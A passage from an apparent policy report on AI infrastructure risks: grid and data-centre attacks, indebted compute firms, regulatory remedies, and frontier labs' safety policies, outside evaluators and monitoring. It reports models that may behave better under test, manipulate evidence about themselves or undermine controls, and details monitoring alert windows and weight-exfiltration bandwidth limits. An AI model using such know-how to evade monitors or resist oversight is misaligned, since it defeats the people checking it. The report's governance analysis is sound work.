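The attack could also run in the opposite direction. A hacker who manipulated when a data centre's computers work might make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts. The Virginia grid survived a net loss of about 3,800 megawatts in July 2026, so one such site would rarely endanger a large grid. Control over 38 of them at once could cause a change as large as the Virginia loss, which would be a more serious threat. The power company would see the effect, but only the data centres' owners could find the cause in their own systems.

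### The failure of an indebted infrastructure firm

Central banks have warned about the financial risks of the expansion. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half to come from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt, so a fall in AI valuations could cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders. The European Central Bank had warned of stretched technology valuations a month earlier.

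The largest companies have less and less spare cash, and Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds its operating cash flow. Alphabet can borrow easily, but specialist companies that rent out AI chips are more vulnerable. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had an operating profit of $52 million in the third quarter of 2025 and interest costs of $311 million. It also had more than $55 billion of contracted future revenue, so its survival depended heavily on whether its customers could honor their contracts.

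In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes the underlying danger as a mismatch in timing. Companies build first and expect returns later, so lenders risk losses if the returns come too late.

Chips used as collateral can lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with an $8 billion loan and repays the loan in equal parts over five years. After two years it still owes $4.8 billion. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth $4.9 billion and just cover the debt. If they lose 40% a year, they are worth $3.6 billion, and the lender could lose $1.2 billion if the company defaults. Several defaults at once would put many used chips on the market and push prices down further.

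No single authority sees all the borrowing before a failure. Bank regulators can examine loans from banks, while state insurance regulators see only what insurers hold. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, disclose less. When the American car-parts maker First Brands collapsed in September 2025, lenders were left trying to work out who had a claim on which assets. Lenders could face a similar problem if a data-centre company that borrows through many subsidiaries failed.

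Once the company enters bankruptcy, the court can stop lenders from immediately seizing the chips. But the court's main concern is the value left for creditors, and it treats a hospital that uses the computers like any other customer. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the sites running while the customers recovered their data. Britain has special insolvency rules that keep energy and water networks operating, but none for data centres.

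The US government could then face pressure to rescue the company. David Sacks ruled this out for AI developers in November 2025, writing that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that others would take a failed company's place. *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said the government will not be a "liability shield" for the industry. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related spending added almost one percentage point to US economic growth in the first half of 2025. A government will find it harder to refuse a rescue as growth depends more on this spending.

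A refusal to bail out a data-centre owner would be more credible if its customers could leave safely. Other companies can replace a failed owner, as Sacks argues, but not immediately. Regulators could require owners that serve hospitals or banks to set aside enough money to operate for, say, 90 days after a failure, and to keep a tested plan for moving customers elsewhere. Shareholders and lenders would still bear their losses.

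### Six remedies

The table compares how each remedy would help in the three cases. Its effects assume adequate staff and funding, which many existing bodies lack.

| Remedy | Attack on a data centre | Attack on a power company | Failure of an indebted firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-infrastructure designation | Useful if binding security rules follow | Helps to protect data centres that lose power | Little effect |
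| Oversight of critical suppliers | Good for banks; hospitals need separate rules | Useful if power companies' suppliers are included | Early warning, but only about designated firms |
| Lead agency | Faster response | Faster warnings between industries | Little effect without financial powers |
| Coordinating council | Finds shared weak points in advance | Finds gaps between regulators | Could combine data on lending |
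| New authority | Could set priorities for restoring service | Could require developers to give warnings | Could require plans for customers to move |
| International body | Useful for attacks abroad | Can spread warnings | Can compare exposure across countries |

### Designation as critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency, but data centres don't have their own sector. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector, with CISA in charge. It argues that no agency now leads the response when somebody attacks a data centre. It also says data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, so the problem may be as much that responsibilities overlap as that nobody is responsible.

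Designating data centres as critical infrastructure may achieve little on its own. The UK government did so in 2024, which improved their access to official help but didn't require their owners to do anything. In policy material on its planned reforms, the government acknowledges that data centres still had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience.

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add binding duties. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, says it would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Owners would have to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres day to day. Gowling WLG, in *Regulating data centres*, expected the bill to become law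 later in 2026, but its main duties would not apply until further regulations were made.

The bill would generally cover data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The American Security Project's proposal would use the 100-megawatt threshold from Trump's permitting order to concentrate on the most strategic sites. That threshold makes sense for protecting national AI capacity but would miss small sites that many patients rely on. In July 2022, extreme heat disabled two data centres at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London and disrupted 371 computer systems. A better test for public services would be how many essential users depend on a site and how quickly those users could switch to another.

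### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further by supervising some technology companies directly. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives them this power and requires banks, insurers and investment firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how supervisors used these registers to assess how many institutions relied on each supplier, whether it supported critical work and how easily another company could replace it. Suppliers could challenge the assessment before the final decision.

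In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to financial firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and several data-centre operators (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). They can examine a supplier's security, subcontractors and incident reporting (Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers*, 2025). They can fine a supplier that withholds information, but otherwise they mostly make recommendations. If a supplier ignores a serious recommendation, national regulators can tell financial firms to stop using it. That threat is hard to carry out when thousands of firms depend on the same cloud provider.

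The UK acted more slowly. The Treasury had been able to designate suppliers since January 2025 but had not done so by October, when an Amazon fault in northern Virginia disrupted Lloyds Banking Group, London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why Amazon was not on the list, according to Computer Weekly (2025). A Treasury official later told MPs that a decision would take about six months once regulators had supplied names, Financial Institutions News reported.

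The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026, 18 months after its power to do so took effect and almost nine months after the outage. The regulators now jointly oversee them, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four companies must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly during major incidents. In a case like the March drone strikes, the duty to communicate should give British banks earlier and clearer information than Amazon's Gulf customers received.

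According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers and contingency plans. This matters because a regulator can't make every bank's software work in a second location. But if every bank plans to move to the same backup region, that region may not have enough capacity for all of them, and only a regulator that sees many banks' plans together is likely to notice the problem.

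Hospitals benefit much less from this system, because the UK regulators can oversee only the services the four companies provide to financial firms. The cybersecurity bill would let other regulators designate critical suppliers too, including those that serve NHS hospitals. The case for this is strong. In June 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, delayed thousands of appointments and operations. A year later one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

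Supplier oversight could also help with an indebted company, but only if the regulator has designated it. The companies on the current UK list are among the world's richest. The Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Staff numbers may limit how many firms can be added. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU team at about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each company.

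US bank regulators already have a narrower version of this power. A 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and the Federal Reserve has used that authority to inspect an Amazon facility. Congress could extend the approach to suppliers of hospitals and power companies without creating a new agency. Each regulator would first need a register like the EU's, because it can't identify critical suppliers without knowing which organizations use them.

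### A lead agency

A president can name a lead agency in a day. The American Security Project favours CISA for the role, and would have it chair a permanent group with the agencies responsible for water, energy and communications. The group would map how data centres depend on other services and run joint exercises in which experts attack the systems to find weaknesses. This work would be especially useful for power companies, because no single agency understands electricity, water and AI equally well.

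However, the proposal would make the mapping mandatory but create the group by agreement between agencies. An agreement can bind the agencies that sign it, but it can't force a private water company to reveal which valves or software it relies on. To require that, the agencies would have to use powers they already hold or get new ones from Congress.

CISA also has fewer people for the job, having lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That March, its parent department abolished the advisory council that had given industry and government a protected place to discuss threats. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that deep cuts to agencies weaken trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks. If CISA had the title without the staff, it could even make matters worse if other agencies assumed that CISA was dealing with a problem.

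The Super Intelligence Force is closer to the president and could settle disputes between departments faster. However, none of the four leaders named in October runs the energy or health department or regulates banks. The task force could call those departments during a crisis, but this would work better if they had already agreed who would make each decision.

China has a stronger form of central coordination. Under rules in force since 2021, its cyberspace regulator coordinates the protection of critical computer systems, while the ministries responsible for each industry decide which systems count as critical. This arrangement still relies on specialists in each field, but it also gives one regulator influence over both security and online speech, which democracies have good reason to avoid.

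### A coordinating council

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), chaired by the treasury secretary, to look for dangers that individual financial regulators might miss. It can recommend stricter rules for an activity, and the responsible regulator must adopt them or explain within 90 days why it has not. It can also place a large non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision.

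The council's power to recommend has worked at least once. In 2012 it proposed reforms to money-market funds after the Securities and Exchange Commission had failed to agree on any, and the commission adopted its own reforms in 2014. The council has had less success with its power to designate companies. It designated four, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, but a court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and by late 2018 none of the four was still designated.

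Before an indebted AI company failed, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) could help by bringing together what regulators know about its loans. But a business that mainly rents out computers isn't a financial company, so FSOC could not normally place it under Federal Reserve supervision, and regulators couldn't use the special process for closing down large financial companies that are failing. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the council would form a working group on AI. The group could usefully start by listing who has lent money against AI chips.

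A similar council for infrastructure would include the regulators of electricity, water, health, finance and communications. The most valuable feature to copy would be the duty to act or explain within a fixed time. After Amazon's October 2025 outage, such a council could have asked each regulator to report which essential services would fail in a repeat. The council would be too slow to manage an attack in progress, so emergencies would still require a lead agency.

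### A new authority

A new regulator could have powers that no existing body holds, such as telling cloud providers to restore service to hospitals first, requiring AI developers to warn the targets of attacks, and making indebted owners plan for their customers' departure. Ramzanali and Lenhart's proposed digital agency is one possible model, but Congress would have to agree on its duties and transfer some powers from existing regulators.

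Merging agencies can be disruptive. When the Department of Homeland Security brought together 22 agencies in 2003, government auditors immediately classed the merger as high-risk because of its scale. A new AI authority could be much smaller if it left electricity, water and banking with their current regulators and took on only the duties that nobody has.

An independent investigator would be smaller still. The National Transportation Safety Board can't regulate airlines or railways, but it can investigate any cause of an accident and publish recommendations. In 2022 the US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board partly on that model. Two years later the board published a report that severely criticized Microsoft for failing to stop Chinese hackers from reading officials' email. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating attacks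 on telephone companies. A board for infrastructure failures would need to be established by law, with fixed terms for its members, to survive a change of government.

### An international body

National bodies can't trace every failure to its source. A fault in Virginia stopped British websites, and the strikes in the Gulf hit American-owned computers serving local banks. Kahn reports that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea, so a conflict there could also cut the links customers need to move their work. The security researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who interviewed senior officials around the world about such choke points, told Kahn that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

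Existing international bodies mostly study and advise. A network of government AI institutes from several countries compares ways of testing models, and a United Nations scientific panel assesses evidence about AI, but neither can inspect a data centre. A body with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would need a treaty and the support of the countries that host most of the computers. China and the United States would have particular reason to keep foreign inspectors away from sites also used for military work.

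Many governments would also lack a suitable national partner. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found independent AI oversight bodies in only 28 of 135 countries. Where governments had a framework for AI, the index found evidence that they were carrying it out in only 55% of cases. The data, which end in September 2025, concern AI policy generally, so some of these countries may still have capable regulators for banks or electricity.

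Finance offers a more practical model. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, can't make law. But since 2011 it has published a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. The EU and UK have begun similar cooperation on technology suppliers, with an agreement to share information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear on both the EU and UK lists of critical suppliers. If US regulators joined the EU and UK, all three could agree on one list and test together what would happen if a supplier on it failed.

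## Can companies' own safety governance keep up with their growth?

While governments work out who is responsible for shared risks, a US developer still largely decides whether its own new model is safe enough to use or sell. State laws mostly require it to follow its own published policy, so that policy has to keep up with the company's growth. Automated safety checks can expand as the company adds computers, but it is harder to expand the work of people who read the evidence, argue about it and sometimes reject a model.

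### How a safety policy works

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Twelve developers had published one by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A policy lists dangers and sets a capability threshold for each. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches a higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

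If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, or can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) and protects the model's weights against theft.

Finally, someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and in the three cases here the first decision belongs to people who also want the product to succeed. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit foundation's board can halt a release. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

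| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control and automated AI research |
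| Who approves a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Company leaders | Launch Review forum |
| Threshold set in FLOPs | None | None | None |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the document. Legal duties have already led the company to address more dangers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

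Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this but calls the new governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

### What happened to the compute triggers

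Companies' early safety policies used compute to decide when to test models. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, and OpenAI after every twofold increase. The thresholds in the current policies depend on what a model can do.

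Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a measure of growth. The company reaches it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. In the policy's example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain.

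Suppose Anthropic instead bought 27 times as much compute in a year while efficiency tripled. The gain would again be 27 × 3 = 81, but the threshold would not apply, because the extra speed came from hardware. No amount of new hardware can therefore trigger this safeguard by itself.

OpenAI sets its highest threshold for self-improving AI well above Anthropic's limit. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches that threshold if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A threefold acceleration would far exceed Anthropic's limit but still fall well short of OpenAI's.

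A company's total compute is a good guide to how much activity its safety staff have to watch, though compute is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Developers could keep their capability thresholds and also review their monitoring, security and staffing each time their total compute doubles.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company rewrote that policy in February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

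Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 that it might release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a comparable one, according to Fortune (2025).

The argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company follows it, the one with the weakest policy can lead all the others to loosen theirs. The argument also limits what a company has to do after crossing a threshold. When Anthropic's research accelerates enough, its plan calls for ambitious security projects, central logs of all important development work, tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review, but it does not require the company to stop training.

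### When somebody else owns the computers

A safety policy is harder to carry out in a rented data centre because the owner controls the building, the machines and the staff who can touch them, while the developer controls its own accounts and encryption keys. Both have to protect the model's weights, which must be in a chip's memory in usable form for the model to run. Nvidia's recent chips can shield data from the owner's software, but someone with physical access to the machine may still be able to reach it. At Colossus 1, where Anthropic rents capacity, the owner is SpaceXAI, a competitor.

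The two companies need to cooperate, for example to limit outgoing data, because in a rented building the landlord may run the network equipment that enforces the limits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, which gives guards much longer to notice. Anthropic began using limits of this kind in 2025.

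Which company can detect misuse depends on how the customer gets access to the model. A developer that sells access directly can examine suspicious requests. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. It runs the copies itself and has told customers that the developers can't see their prompts, so Amazon has to detect the misuse. If an attacker splits the work between Bedrock and the developer's own service, each company sees only part of it.

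A developer can usually close an account or stop a training run within minutes. The company that owns the data center can cut off the network or the power. This affects far more than one program, but it would still work if an attacker or a model had taken over the developer's own controls. Data center owners have sometimes restricted customers. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit, seven weeks after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data during its inquiry, and it relied on the newspaper's report to know where to look.

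Rental contracts should therefore name the people at each company who can order a shutdown, and both sides should practise shutdowns. The companies also need a way to share evidence of abuse without giving the infrastructure provider a general right to read customers' data.

### OpenAI's promises to its neighbours

On 5 November 2026, two days after an election in which many voters backed limits on data centres, OpenAI published commitments for the sites it uses (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It promised to pay the full cost of their electricity and grid upgrades, to provide financial guarantees in case it delays or cancels a project, and to reduce the sites' power use when demand on the grid is high. It also promised to publish building plans and noise forecasts before construction, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with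 local officials, except narrow ones that protect security and trade secrets.

Each site will have a published "local compact" with its own terms, yearly updates and a local contact. Publishing the terms makes it easier for residents to notice a broken promise, but gives them much less protection than a contract they could enforce in court. OpenAI also rents most of its sites, so it will need owners such as Oracle to cooperate. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to make some of the commitments compulsory, including payment for electricity, and those laws would bind its competitors too.

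OpenAI's commitments cover bills, noise and jobs, while its other policies cover the security of models. But the commitment about slowing computers to help the grid could also be useful for safety, because a site that can do this quickly has some of the equipment and practice it would need to pause a dangerous workload.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although their data centres run Anthropic and OpenAI models.

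The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable that Stan sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

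These are useful first steps, particularly for companies with less developed safety programmes than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But the timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. And because each company hires its own auditor, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but they also answer to a public regulator, follow common accounting standards and can be sued by investors.

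### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can see more than outsiders who test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. These tests also miss faults in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some of its computers. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

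The terms of these arrangements differ a great deal. The table compares three that outside groups have described with the auditors under the accord.

| Check | Who chooses | Who pays | What the company can change | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Nobody | Anthropic could edit the text | Anthropic, then METR |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Nobody, though Anthropic gave free use of its models | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | METR |
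| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI approves each evaluator | Nobody, though OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can ask for redactions | Transluce |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | Not in the timetable | Not in the timetable |

Anthropic has given up some control over outside reviews in the past year. It had the right to veto the whole of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can no longer veto their reports but can still require narrow redactions.

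In November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but that the pilots look much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as its way of meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

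Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits on outside assessors. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about.

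The agreement also has strengths. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes directly to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. That committee, which can halt a release, will also receive the unredacted report, including evidence the public can't see.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, according to the organization's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this arrangement "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Companies would then find it much harder to ignore an unwelcome result.

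### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outside checks can correct a company. In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the danger of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

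The August report brought a more serious disagreement. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the company had passed that point. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

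In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The underlying study was small for such an important question. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, staffing and compute. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They were still confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

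METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers reduced it to 1.4. Such data can't show whether the true figure is just above or just below two, so a threshold of exactly two invites argument when the company most needs to act. Anthropic could start preparing the safeguards at a second, lower threshold of, say, 1.5. Its policy already suggests that earlier thresholds may be sensible.

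At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling counts.

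If the July models had crossed the threshold, the company took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that delay allows as much progress as about eight months did before. Outside review probably shortened the delay, though the dates alone can't prove it.

Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR notes that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have drawn different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for the study but supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let legislators examine the evidence without giving it to rival developers.

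Anthropic also uses its own models as reviewers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Such reviews may find mistakes quickly and cheaply. But Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced models might manipulate the evidence about themselves, so a model's approval can't replace a person's.

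### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop valuable work for safety reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

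OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

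That could leave a model running for an hour. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent could write 360,000 tokens in that time, which is plenty to attack a poorly protected network. Isolation from the internet therefore has to stop most harm before any person responds.

OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers. If OpenAI triples that inference, it must also triple the computing power for monitoring. It can do that by buying more chips, but hiring experienced investigators is harder. If the number of alerts triples too, OpenAI must either add staff or make the automated system better at dismissing false alarms without missing real ones.

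The pause is strong evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay after a serious incident, but weaker evidence that its policy works before one happens, because the break-in had already occurred. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so the warning delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it.

### Staff doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

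OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. Any policy that focuses on release therefore has a weakness.

A company's employees see the evidence about its models first. If many of them doubt a model that the official process has approved, evaluators should find out why. The unnamed employees in the Axios report may not represent their colleagues, and Axios did not publish the tests behind their fears. Evaluators could learn how common such doubts are by running an anonymous survey of everyone who worked on the model, and repeating it for each model.

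### Release dates and test time

METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own and called the assessment preliminary.

METR published that summary on 1 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released models faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. One team of evaluators spending ten business days on each of the four in turn would need eight weeks, a week longer than Google took to release them.

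The comparison is a little unfair, because several teams can work at once and a minor update may need only a short test. Longer tests before each release also wouldn't address models already in use inside the company. Permanent access solves more of the problem, because evaluators can follow a model through training and finish most of their work before its release. Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what can happen without it. Each appeared more than two months after the report it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by the time METR published the second review.

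The policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company learn from its mistakes, but it also lets the company move a threshold when its models get close to it. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between its last two risk reports. An evaluator could guard against abuse by testing each new model against both the previous and current versions of the policy.

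### Records that would settle the question

The dispute about whether company governance is keeping up continues partly because companies rarely publish the records that would answer it. For each frontier model, a developer could record:

- when staff first used it internally, and when outside evaluators first had access
- how many working days they had, and what access the company refused
- which objections remained when the company approved the model, and who overruled them
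- any release, training run or internal use that the company delayed or blocked, and why.

A company that has never blocked a release may have safe models or a weak safety process. Evaluators could help distinguish the two by recording their own recommendation on each release before they learn the company's decision. If they recommended a delay five times and the company agreed only once, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the process.

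Companies should also report how many people work full time on safety and security, and compare that number with their research staff and their compute. Automated monitoring can replace some human work, so a falling ratio would not prove neglect, but it would be a reason to check whether the monitoring is good enough.

Evaluators can test a company's monitoring system by planting harmless imitations of dangerous behaviour and counting how many it catches. Suppose the system catches 99% of violations, and the company then triples the number of agents it runs. If each agent is as likely to misbehave as before, the number of missed violations also triples. To keep that number constant, the system would have to catch about 99.67% of violations.

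Publishing the full records could help attackers and competitors, so companies could give the details to evaluators and board committees and publish only the totals. The six companies that signed the accord must have their minimum standards ready by 31 January, and could agree to keep these records in the same format.
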